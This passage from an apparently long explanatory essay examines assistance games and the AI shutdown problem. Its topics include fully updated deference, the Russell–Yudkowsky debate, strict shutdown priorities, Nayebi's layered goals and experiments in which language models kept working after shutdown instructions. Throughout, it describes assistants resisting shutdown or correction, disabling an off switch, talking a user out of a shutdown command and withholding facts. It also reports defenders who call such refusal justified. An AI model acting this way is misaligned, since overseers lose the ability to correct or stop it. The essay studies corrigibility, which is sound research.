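The last possibility is uncertainty that no observation could resolve. The assistant eventually concludes that it has learned all it can, then maximizes the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, as the optimal assistant in the 2016 paper does in its deployment phase. That average is a fixed reward function, so the assistant has no more reason to accept shutdown than if it had started with one.

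### Resisting before it has learned

The assistant can resist before it finishes learning. In the garden example, it disobeys Ana while it still gives vegetables and flowers a 50% probability each, because it expects to know the answer later. Yudkowsky argues that this holds for any assistant that reasons at least as well as we do, because if we can predict that it will end up wanting to run things without us, it can predict this too and will act on it now. He thinks reasoning at a high human level would be enough, and perhaps somewhat less.

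The same reasoning applies to repairs. Suppose the designers notice that the meadow is missing from the list and try to add it. The assistant judges the change by its current prior, which gives the meadow no chance of being right. By that standard, the change can only make the assistant more likely to leave the garden unplanted, so it has a reason to resist.

Not every difference between the assistant's final reward function and the true one leads to conflict. The Arbital entry lists exceptions. The two functions might differ on mediocre outcomes but have the same best one. The assistant's goal might be a limited task that leaves everything else alone. Its preferred outcome might be good enough that people don't object. Or the assistant might lose more by fighting than it would gain. In the garden, the assistant gives in if resisting Ana would lower the expected reward by more than 30. This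 last exception offers the least protection against a very capable assistant, which could resist while losing little.

### Is it wrong to refuse?

Some defenders of assistance games accept that an optimal assistant may refuse to be switched off, and deny that this is a fault. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, parents who care about the toddler don't grant the wish. Likewise, an assistant with the right prior and human model refuses only when it expects refusing to be better for Ana, and on average it is correct. She gets a garden worth 90 instead of 60.

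Ana might reply that she would rather have a worse garden than an assistant that overrules her. The right reward function would then include this preference. If she loses 40 by being overruled, staying on is worth only 50 and the assistant lets her switch it off. If she loses 20, it overrules her. The toddler comparison also assumes that the parents know better, which most people accept. Whether the assistant knows better than Ana depends on whether its prior and human model are right, and she can't easily check either.

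The same defenders don't think it matters that the assistant ends up maximizing a fixed reward function. A fixed reward function is dangerous when people write it down, because they will leave things out. An assistant in an assistance game has a strong reason to get the function right before maximizing it. If it could go on improving the world for a billion years, spending a thousand of them to learn one fact about the reward would take up a millionth of that time. That would be worthwhile if the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the rest. Such an assistant would not rush to dig up a meadow, as long as meadows were among the things it could learn about.

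Another defence treats the missing reward as a separate problem. If the true reward is on the list, the assistant is wrong to refuse only if it has made some other mistake, such as overestimating how well it can learn. AI systems can make such mistakes under any approach to alignment, and more capable assistants should make fewer of them. The defence is right that the danger lies in the prior and the human model, but what counts as a mistake also depends on them. The assistant that dug up the meadow reasoned correctly from its prior, so a more capable assistant with the same prior would also dig it up, and would do so faster.

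A good reasoner might also notice that its list of reward functions is incomplete. Suppose Ana keeps objecting, calmly and for reasons that don't look like confusion, until her objections have a probability of one in a billion under every reward function on the list. The assistant should then suspect that something is missing and look for new reward functions, which would save the meadow. But Bayes' rule only compares the possibilities already on the list, as the macchiato example showed, so the designer would have to add a method for proposing new ones. The assistant's model of people must also not make her objections too probable. If the assistant thinks that people often panic about change, her objections will never look unlikely enough to make it doubt its list.

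### What corrigibility was meant to provide

The objection matters most to researchers who expect designers to get the prior or the human model wrong. They want an assistant that accepts correction so that it doesn't have to learn the right values on the first attempt. According to the objection, uncertainty about the reward doesn't produce such an assistant without a solution to the harder problem, which is finding a way of learning values that gives the right answer when the assistant has unlimited evidence.

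This conclusion does not reject assistance games altogether. An assistant that is still learning may defer for a long time and do useful work meanwhile. Research on human psychology might also advance quickly enough that the best available prior is always good enough for the AI systems of the time. But premise 6 limits this hope, because the assistant will defer only if it cannot foresee how well it will learn or expects to learn so badly that shutdown is still the better option. In the garden, the second condition requires an expected accuracy below 60%.

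People also disagree about how wrong the final reward function would be. Nearly everything people do and say shows that they don't want to be killed, so an assistant would need an odd prior to miss this. It is harder to learn what people want in situations nobody has faced. Ana's choices today give very little evidence about which distant future she would prefer, so an assistant that relied only on her actions would have to extrapolate far from a crude model such as noisy rationality. It would do better if it could also learn from what she says, although people sometimes say things they don't mean.

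### Russell and Yudkowsky

Alexander's essay illustrates the objection with an AI that has learned to care about only one thing people want, their favourite colour. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips of that colour, which it guesses is blue. People try to switch it off, arguing that if they are left in charge, they will at least use the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

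Russell replied that this AI is certain that people want paperclips, which could happen only if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. An assistance game should start from a weak prior and narrow it gradually, while the AI asks permission and acts cautiously. He thought the example only repeated the familiar point that an AI with a fixed goal has an incentive to stop people from switching it off.

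Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop learning before it is certain. Once more evidence is no longer worth the effort of getting it, the AI maximizes the average over the remaining possibilities. He worries that with any rule for learning values that anyone can now write down, this average will be so far from human values that maximizing it destroys everything people care about.

Russell also applied the off-switch game to an AI's plan to stay on and learn, treating "do nothing, keep observing" as the action the AI proposes. If the human might object, perhaps because the AI is blocking a railway line, the AI has a reason to let her decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he asked, "what's the issue?"

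His argument works if the AI can learn something from the human's objection. If Ana is rational, knows the whole plan and still wants the assistant off, she must have a reason worth more than 30 to her, and an assistant whose list includes such reasons should obey. The assistant that has never considered the meadow can't draw this conclusion. Observing is harmless, but the assistant is staying on so that it can plant the garden afterwards, and planting it does the harm.

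They also disagreed about small errors. Russell supposed that the prior excludes the true reward function but includes a close substitute, so that an AI maximizing the substitute gives people 99.9% of what they could have had. People would probably still be far better off than without its help. Alexander wrote that the objection applies even if the learned reward function is only 0.1% different from the true one. Both claims can be true, because Russell was measuring the loss to people and Alexander was measuring the error in the function. An AI with a slightly wrong function may resist correction either way, but the harm depends on whether a small error in the function causes only a small loss. Skalse and Abate found that mild errors in the human model can produce large errors in the learned reward, which is a reason not to assume that the loss would be small.

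Alexander suggested that assistance games only move the problem up a level, since somebody still has to write down the rules for inferring what people want. Russell compared this to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number and giving a method for calculating square roots, with a proof that it works, which would be real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. He thought finding one would be progress towards an AI that nobody needs to stop, which Alexander calls a sovereign, but not towards an AI that people can stop.

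Each side therefore concedes a good deal if the other is right about the prior. Yudkowsky accepts that the AI would be aligned if its prior and human model led to the right values. On Arbital he writes that its designers could let it improve itself as fast as it liked, and that it would probably be careful while learning once they told it how fragile the world is. It would still refuse a shutdown order it disagreed with, and would not let anyone correct a faulty line in its code. Russell accepts that the AI won't want people to switch it off if the prior excludes the truth and everything close to it, though he thinks a designer should never choose such a prior.

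Alexander concludes that the debate depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that it can't correct. The earlier examples of misspecification show that this can happen when the list of rewards is short or the human model is crude. They don't show how likely it is with the much broader priors that Russell has in mind, and neither side offers a calculation. The objection refutes the claim that reward uncertainty makes an assistant safe to switch off regardless of its prior, but it doesn't show that a good enough prior is unattainable.

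### Doubt that survives the evidence

Yudkowsky says that when people try to shut the AI down, we usually think it has reached the wrong conclusion and will keep reaching wrong ones. In his view, a solution within this approach would need the AI to think the same about itself.

Suppose the garden assistant gives a 20% probability to "Ana wants something I haven't thought of", in which case planting would be worth −100. Ana then insists on switching it off, which she is 16 times as likely to do if she wants something it hasn't thought of. The assistant raises its probability of that to 80%. Going ahead with the plan is now worth 0.2 × 90 − 0.8 × 100 = −62, so it stops digging. But it could also stay on and find out what she wants. If it expects to succeed, staying on again looks better than shutdown.

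The assistant prefers shutdown only if it believes that it would reach the wrong answer however much evidence it gathered, even after allowing for that belief. Yudkowsky compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, has told you that you will die in whichever city you choose. Deciding on either city then gives you a reason to choose the other. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the puzzle, and Yudkowsky suggests that they might also describe an AI that expects its own reasoning to fail. He leaves open whether any of them would produce an AI that accepts shutdown.

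### A command that outranks the task

In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues took a more direct route by giving shutdown commands strict priority. Their assistant compares options by obedience first, and by the task only when obedience is equal. Each possible outcome in their model specifies whether the assistant shuts down and what happens to the task. The human prefers the assistant to shut down if she has given the command and to keep running if she hasn't.

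A bonus for obedience would have to grow with the number of tasks, because disobeying gains 30 in one garden but 150 if five gardens are waiting. An infinite bonus would outweigh any gain, but the assistant could no longer compare one garden with another, because infinity plus 60 is the same as infinity plus 90.

The strict priority blocks the objection at premise 4. Staying on to learn may be worth 90 and shutting down 60, but the assistant doesn't compare them once Ana has given the command. The priority also doesn't weaken as the assistant learns, because the designers build it in. Benavoli and colleagues advise against learning the priority from people's choices. If the data didn't record whether the person had given the command, the assistant would learn only whether people usually want it on or off, and would then ignore half of Ana's instructions.

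Here the assistant shuts down because of a rule that would work equally well if it were certain of the reward. Its uncertainty about the reward still helps it do the task well, but doesn't cause it to shut down. The rule is also unlikely to match what Ana wants, since few people would want every shutdown command obeyed no matter how much value was lost. The assistant plays optimally for a human whose preferences the designers have altered for safety.

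The model also takes the command as given, so nothing the assistant does affects whether Ana issues it. A real assistant could talk her out of it or hide whatever would alarm her. If the model allowed this, the assistant would count as fully obedient whether she gave the command and it shut down or she never gave the command and it kept running. It would then choose between these outcomes by the value of the garden, which is 90 if it keeps running and 60 if it shuts down, so it would have a reason to make sure that she never asks. The rule would need to cover manipulation as well, which is much harder to define than a command.

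Strict priorities also cause problems when the facts are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else and refuses to drive out for coffee because any drive might kill someone. They argue that a shutdown command is clearer and its effects easier to prepare for. An aircraft's autopilot can be designed to hand over to a pilot or enter a safe state. Their argument is plausible for a shutdown button, but less so for a remark that might be an order. An assistant that ranked obedience above the garden would have to keep checking what Ana meant as long as checking made it any more certain.

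The paper also proposes letting people say that two options are incomparable, which gives the assistant a more accurate picture of people with several competing values. If the human is rational, deferring is then never worse than the alternatives. But if the human makes mistakes and the assistant has no uncertainty left, deferring is always worse, as it was in the simpler model. Benavoli and colleagues expect an assistant learning several values at once to stay uncertain longer and defer more often, which postpones the problem.

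### When a shutdown request should count

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), David Thorstad argues that the shutdown requests an AI has to obey depend on the circumstances. For arguments about human extinction, the relevant requirement is that an AI shuts down on request, and doesn't prevent the request, when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. An assistant that refused to abandon Ana's garden could still meet this requirement.

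Thorstad argues that it is easier to meet than the theorems about shutdown suggest. Thornley's theorem is about what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. A dog prefers to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but once its owner tells it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. In the same way, an AI learns from a request to shut down that continuing may be disastrous. Thorstad credits this idea to CIRL. He adds that an AI may also care about whether it has respected a request. He also argues that an AI that often fails to do what people want is still far from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

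Thorstad doesn't discuss fully updated deference, but his argument can be tested against it. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 1% chance that its digging will hit a gas main, which would be worth −1,000, and that otherwise the garden will be worth 90. Digging is then worth about 79 on average, more than the 60 it would get from shutting down. Ana now tells it to shut down. The assistant believes she would do so 95% of the time if there were a gas main and 5% of the time if there weren't. The probability of a gas main rises to 16%, and digging is now worth about −86. Her request has given the assistant a strong reason to stop, as Thorstad says it should.

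This reason is weaker if the assistant has already studied the site plans. It may then start with a probability of one in 10,000 that there is a gas main. After the same request, digging is still worth about 88, so the assistant carries on. With these numbers, a request changes its decision only if its starting probability was above about one in 670. If its prior excludes gas mains altogether, no request will change its decision.

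Also, a reason to stop digging isn't a reason to shut down. The assistant could put down its spade, stay on and ask Ana why she is worried. Suppose she tells it for certain whether there is a gas main, and it lets her take over if there is. It then expects 0.84 × 90 + 0.16 × 60, or about 85. Staying on is harmless if the only question is whether there is a gas main. It becomes dangerous if the assistant is wrong about something that Ana can't explain to it or that its prior excludes. Thorstad acknowledges that his reply fails if the AI is badly confused about human preferences, and he asks those who expect this to defend the assumption. Premise 5 gives a reason to expect some confusion, but Russell and Yudkowsky could not agree on whether it would be bad enough to cause a catastrophe.

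Thorstad also reviews the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who told thirteen language models that the next step in a series of maths problems would shut them down. The three most capable kept going 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt asked them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in the three models it tested when the instructions explained how to comply, and also when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. These results suggest that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. They don't show what an AI would do if it understood a request but had concluded that the person was mistaken.

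His last argument is that some remedies for shutdown resistance make AI systems less useful. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be indifferent to how long they run, so that they would have no reason to prevent a shutdown. In a simple grid game, such an agent can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five, giving it time to collect more coins. It presses the button only about half the time, however many coins the longer run would bring. Thorstad considers this a large loss of usefulness in exchange for protection against a problem that may be rare. How much usefulness is worth giving up depends on the chance that the assistant's final reward function is badly wrong. In the garden, staying on is worth 30 more than shutdown if the list is complete. Obeying every shutdown order is still better if the chance of a missing reward is above 16%, or above 0.3% if a mistake would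 be worth −10,000.

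## Whether optimal play defines alignment

"An assistant is aligned if and only if it plays optimally" combines two claims. The first is that optimal play is enough for alignment, which is false if an assistant could play optimally and we would still refuse to call it aligned. The second is that alignment requires optimal play, which is false if an assistant could play badly and we would still call it aligned. Both claims depend on what "optimally" means. Only the own-beliefs and actual-human readings are worth testing, because no assistant can reliably meet the true-θ reading and the pair reading ignores how the real human behaves.

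### Whether optimal play is enough

Optimal play is not enough for alignment under the own-beliefs reading. Carey's assistant with the sign error and the assistant that dug up Ana's meadow both did harm while playing optimally by their own mistaken beliefs. More generally, any behaviour is optimal under some beliefs. An assistant that floods the garden every morning plays optimally by its own beliefs if it is certain that Ana's reward is 1 when it does so and 0 otherwise. The own-beliefs reading therefore rules out no behaviour until someone specifies which beliefs an assistant may start with.

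Under the actual-human reading, the prior has to match the people the assistant serves, and the human behaves as she really does. The hard case is then an assistant that is optimal and correct but refuses to be switched off, like the garden assistant when Ana's wish is on its list. She gets 90 if it ignores her and 60 if it obeys.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an assistant can have either without the other. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ana treasures her box of old papers, but she always says yes when the assistant asks to throw them out, because she is too busy to read the question. A corrigible assistant that always asks, and would stop if she told it to, earns 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 on average. If the chance that she treasures the papers is only 10%, an assistant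 that is not corrigible, and disables its off switch and throws them out, earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average.

Optimal play guarantees as much benefit as possible, so it can't also guarantee corrigibility. Whether the assistant that correctly refuses is a counterexample depends on what people mean by "aligned". The assistant is aligned if the word means that Ana can expect the best results by her own preferences, but not if it means that she can stop the assistant when someone has made a mistake. Ana can't tell when the first, weaker meaning applies, because an assistant that is right to refuse will give her the same explanation, with the same confidence, as one that refuses because its list omits the meadow.

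### Whether alignment requires optimal play

Suppose the assistant knows that Ana wants vegetables and tries to grow them for her, but it plants the tomatoes in March and frost kills them. A better planner would have waited, so the assistant did not play optimally. Most people would call it a poor gardener but not misaligned.

Outside very small games, every real assistant plays suboptimally to some degree. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' hardness result means that no efficient method can find nearly optimal pairs of policies in general, and even the Minecraft assistant, which clearly helped, is only approximately optimal. If alignment required optimal play, neither that assistant nor one that knocked down the player's walls would count as aligned, so the definition would not help us choose between them.

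The definition could instead require the best policy that the assistant's computer can run. This excuses an assistant with too little computing power. But the one that planted tomatoes in March may have had plenty of computing power and a bad program, in which case it would still count as misaligned.

### Ranking assistants by lost reward

Alignment could also be treated as a matter of degree and measured by lost reward, the gap between the reward the human gets with an assistant and the reward they would get with the best possible one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define a measure of this kind, assistance regret, which needs no prior over θ. But it depends on both the human and the assistant, so a human who signals badly raises it however well the assistant responds.

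Their proof suggests a way to separate the human's contribution to the regret from the assistant's. It bounds the regret by the sum of a term for the shortfall of the joint plan the human is following, a term for how far the assistant lags behind the best responses as that plan changes, and a small term for the chance that the plan changes unusually often. A fair measure of the assistant would use only the second term.

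Even so, lost reward hides a difference that matters. Suppose that a perfect garden is worth 100 to Ana, and compare two assistants.

| Assistant | Usual result | Rare result | Average | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy | 90, every time | None | 90 | 10 |
| Reckless | 100, in 999 gardens out of 1,000 | −9,900 in the other one, where it poisons the well | 90 | 10 |

The sloppy and reckless assistants rank equally, though only the reckless one ever poisons a well. Lowering the value of a poisoned well doesn't remove the problem, because even at −1,000,000, a reckless assistant that poisoned one well in about 100,000 would again tie with the sloppy one.

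A defender of expected reward can accept the tie. Ana's reward function already includes how much she dreads a poisoned well, so if the numbers are right, she should be indifferent between the two assistants. But a tester has to estimate each assistant's expected reward. If the tester watches each one plant 100 gardens, there is a 90% chance that the reckless assistant poisons no well. It then scores 100 and the sloppy one scores 90, so the test will usually rank the reckless assistant first.

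Lost reward also doesn't distinguish incompetence from disloyalty. One assistant might ruin three gardens in ten by mistake, and another might ruin three in ten because it is selling Ana's seeds. Both would lose 30 in reward, but Ana would get rid of the second, while she might give the first another season.

### Motives and behaviour

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability, so an aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, miss a harmful side effect or even build an unaligned AI by accident. Knowing more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

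Christiano's example is an assistant that goes to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, although the operator prefers oranges. Buying apples is not what the operator wants, but Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants, whatever that turns out to be. In AXRP (2021), he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property.

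Optimal play is about behaviour, so the two definitions can disagree.

| Case | Optimal for the real Ana? | Trying to do what she wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys apples on good evidence, but she prefers oranges | Yes | Yes |
| Plants the tomatoes before the frost | No | Yes |
| Digs up the meadow because its list has no meadows | No | Arguably |
| Serves her perfectly, but only because she can switch it off, and she always can | Yes | No |

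The last assistant counts as optimal because the game's expected reward weights each situation by its probability, so a situation that never arises has no effect. An assistant that would rob Ana if she ever lost the off switch has the same expected reward as a loyal one, as long as she never loses it. Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent's behaviour covers every situation, including ones that never arise, so it would distinguish these two assistants.

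Christiano's definition has the opposite weakness, since the assistant that destroyed the meadow can still count as aligned under it. Some readers objected that the definition treats learning what people value as a matter of competence, as though that were less important. Christiano agreed that he should not have used a definition to suggest which problems are more urgent.

The definitions require much of the same behavior from an assistant. Christiano's aligned assistant decides whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be. The coffee assistant made the same calculation, but Christiano's assistant can get it wrong and still be aligned.

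Motives are also harder to identify than behaviour. Christiano admits that it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected people for reproductive success and most of what they do isn't an attempt to maximize it. He finds "what the operator wants" even more problematic, and says that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. In the garden, Ana wants the assistant off and also wants vegetables, and his definition doesn't settle which want the assistant should try to satisfy.

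### The charge of circularity

The assistance game has the same difficulty, although its notation obscures it. Because θ stands for what the human really wants, defining an aligned assistant as one that best satisfies θ can look circular, as if it meant only that an aligned assistant does what it should.

The definition is incomplete because it uses θ without explaining what makes one value of θ the true one. Strictly speaking, it is not circular, because the description of the game never uses the word "aligned". The missing explanation hardly matters for a coffee order, but it matters more when Ana's behaviour and her words conflict, or when she has never thought about the question.

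Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that two people can agree on everything a user does, and on all the mathematics, and still disagree about whether her assistant is aligned, because they hold different normative assumptions about which of her actions are mistakes. Suppose Ana presses latte on six mornings out of ten. One judge thinks she presses it because she wants a latte, and the other thinks she does it out of habit from her old machine. An assistant that makes lattes is optimal according to the first judge but not the second.

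The definition still separates what Ana wants from how her behaviour is evidence of it, and both from what to do while unsure. Unlike a bare appeal to "what she wants", it also has provable consequences. From the definition of the game alone, one can prove that efficient demonstrations may not be the best way to teach, and that an assistant certain of θ gains nothing by letting her decide. These results hold whatever determines θ, but a designer can't use them to check whether the θ in a particular model is the right one.

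### A target without a recipe

Rohin Shah compares assistance games with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more. Shah describes coherent extrapolated volition as English poetry about what we want, and assistance games as "math poetry" about the same thing. Neither explains how to build a system that does what we want. He thinks an assistant with exactly the right set of rewards and the right human model would be good to have. But nobody knows how to specify either correctly, so he does not consider the game a solution to alignment.

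Hadfield-Menell took a similar view when he told Filan that assistance games can identify targets but not how to reach them. He thought they could also show which research is worth funding, and his main example was better methods for estimating uncertainty about what people want.

Shah's second point is that developers now build AI systems differently from the assistant in the game. In the game, the designer writes down a prior and a human model, and the assistant reasons from them. A developer who trains a neural network writes down neither. Training searches a vast number of programs for one that scores well on the training examples, and that program does the reasoning. To be safe in the way an assistance game is meant to ensure, the program would have to be uncertain about what people want and narrow down the possibilities by watching them. But training only constrains what the program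 does on the examples. Many programs behave the same way on those, and only some of them reason like the assistant in the game. Shah would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI came from explicit planning or search.

The Minecraft assistant qualifies this point. Laidlaw and colleagues controlled its prior indirectly, through the houses it trained on. But a designer could not look up or correct in its code what it expects of a building unlike those houses.

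The objection that a trained network may contain no explicit prior has limited force against a definition. Optimality is a property of behaviour, so one can ask whether a network plays optimally without finding a prior inside it. The actual-human reading needs only the correct prior and the human's real behaviour, neither of which is inside the assistant. The objection is stronger against the own-beliefs reading, which judges an assistant by beliefs that a trained network may not have in any recognizable form.

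### Several people, and preferences that change

The game has one human, but most real assistants serve more than one. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study a robot that watches several people work and then acts to maximize the sum of their rewards. Each person wants the robot to maximize their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

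Suppose the coffee assistant makes one pot for Ana, who likes six scoops, and Ben, who likes two. It watches each of them make a cup and uses the average, which is four scoops. If Ana knows this, she can put ten scoops in her cup, which raises the average to the six she likes. Fickinger and colleagues show that when a robot uses a common form of IRL, a person can quickly compute the best way to mislead it, which is to exaggerate as Ana does.

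A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that any method of collective choice is open to manipulation unless it lets one person decide or limits the choice to two outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues get around this by having the robot learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. If Ana has to drink her ten-scoop cup, for example, lying is unpleasant for her. They prove that if people care enough about the direct results of their own actions, honesty is everyone's best policy whatever method the robot uses. In a vote by three people among three options, giving the vote itself some direct value to the voter reduced the share of preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

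Even if people are honest about their preferences, that doesn't settle what the robot should maximize. Fickinger and colleagues use the sum of everyone's rewards, but mention that one could instead maximize the reward of the person who is worst off. Optimal play for a group is undefined until someone chooses how to combine the members' rewards, and the definition of the game doesn't specify how.

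A more basic doubt is whether an assistant should serve preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are not fundamental, because people construct them from their values and reasons. Preferences also change. The assistance game can model some changes, such as a person learning which coffee she likes, because she is discovering a fixed θ. But if she takes up a new way of life or adapts to oppressive circumstances, her later preferences are not better informed than her earlier ones, and no single θ describes both.

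θ does change in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' repeated game, but nothing the assistant does can influence how. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that this influence is the real difficulty, since interaction with AI systems helps to form people's preferences. If alignment means satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects a person's agency from one that has shaped her to want what it provides. The campaign that turned Ana into a latte drinker was a case of this.

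Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. For a general assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant as the standard instead. Citing the assistance game, they say such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When she faces a hard choice between options she can't compare, it helps her make an informed decision and stays neutral about which is best. If she angrily asks it to harm somebody, it might talk her out of it or refuse. The optimal assistant in the game has a reason to refuse only if she would regret the harm, or if her reward function gives weight to the other person.

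This standard covers cases that the game handles badly, but it is much less precise. Nobody can prove a theorem about "a good assistant" until someone defines the term, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to negotiate what the standard includes.

### Giving the truth some probability

The simplest repair to the definition restricts the beliefs an assistant may start with. An assistant would be aligned if it plays optimally with an accurate human model and a prior that gives the true θ a probability above zero. This rules out Carey's assistant and, unless Ana wants the garden flooded, the assistant that floods it.

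Requiring only that the truth have a probability above zero is a weak condition, though. An assistant that gives the truth a probability of one in a million will find it eventually, but it can dig up a meadow long before then. A useful minimum would have to be higher when a mistake could do more harm and lower when the assistant will see more evidence before it acts, so it would be different for every task.

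Nobody can check whether the true θ is on the list without already knowing it. A longer list is more likely to include the true θ but makes the calculations harder. Having the true θ on the list doesn't produce deference either, because the objection from fully updated deference still applies.

### Doing well under many priors

A designer can choose a set of plausible priors instead of a single one and require good results under all of them. In the garden example, shutting down is worth 60 and staying on is worth 90 − 190m, where m is again the probability that the list omits Ana's true wish.

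| Largest m in the set | Worst result from staying on | Worst result from shutting down | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 60 | Stay on |
| 10% | 71 | 60 | Stay on |
| 20% | 52 | 60 | Shut down |
| 100% | −100 | 60 | Shut down |

An assistant that prepares for values of m up to 20% lets Ana switch it off, and she loses 30 if the list was complete. If the set includes every possible prior, the assistant will refuse any task that could be harmful under some reward function, which is nearly every task. The designer therefore has to choose which priors to include, which raises the same questions as choosing a single prior, though a mistake may do less damage.

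In some games, robustness doesn't require this much caution. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their pragmatic robot's strategy maximally empowering because a person can steer the robot to any goal it considers, whatever its prior. This holds only in action-separable games, and only for people who know how the robot will interpret them.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms use no prior, but the assistant has to see the reward after every round. In a garden, the assistant would have to plant first and then find out how Ana likes the result, which is acceptable for lettuces but not for a meadow that won't grow back.

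### A separate duty to accept shutdown

The last repair adds a condition that doesn't depend on the assistant's beliefs. Carey proposed a small, verifiable shutdown module, and Benavoli and colleagues gave shutdown commands strict priority. Nayebi works out a fuller version in which the assistant has five separate goals, ranked in this order:

1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
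3. Make only true statements.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi first proves that some separation is necessary. No single reward function can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every problem where the assistant can shut down, can tamper with its own reward, and faces disasters that its reward function wrongly scores as positive.

Nayebi combines the five goals into a weighted sum. He limits how much the task can be worth, so the weights can be set far enough apart that no gain on the task outweighs a failure to wait. If the task can be worth between −100 and 100 points, his conditions require the weight on waiting to be more than 400 times the weight on the task. Every optimal policy for this sum then waits for the human whenever it can. The result holds whatever the human and the assistant each know and however often she makes mistakes,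 so it avoids the cases Garber and colleagues found in which a better-informed human gave the assistant less reason to ask.

Still, in Garber and colleagues' example of deleting files, an assistant that always waits and tells the human nothing gets less reward than it would under the best pair of policies. Telling her everything it knows would remove the loss, but Nayebi's third goal only requires the assistant to say true things. It can leave out relevant facts, and a person who hears only some of them may approve a bad plan.

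Obedience also doesn't guarantee that the human benefits. Nayebi needs two more assumptions for that. The human must switch the assistant off whenever she should expect its plan to be worse than stopping, and stopping must not be harmful on average. The first assumption fails if Ana is too busy to read the questions, and it fails for the toddler in the driverless car. The second may fail if the car stops on a motorway.

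A real system would also have to learn the goals. Nayebi proves that small errors in learning and planning lead to a correspondingly small chance of failure, so the remaining risk is that the training data don't cover the situations that matter. The guarantee applies only while the goals remain in place. If someone tampers with the assistant, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the altered version will ever resist correction, though checking its behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.
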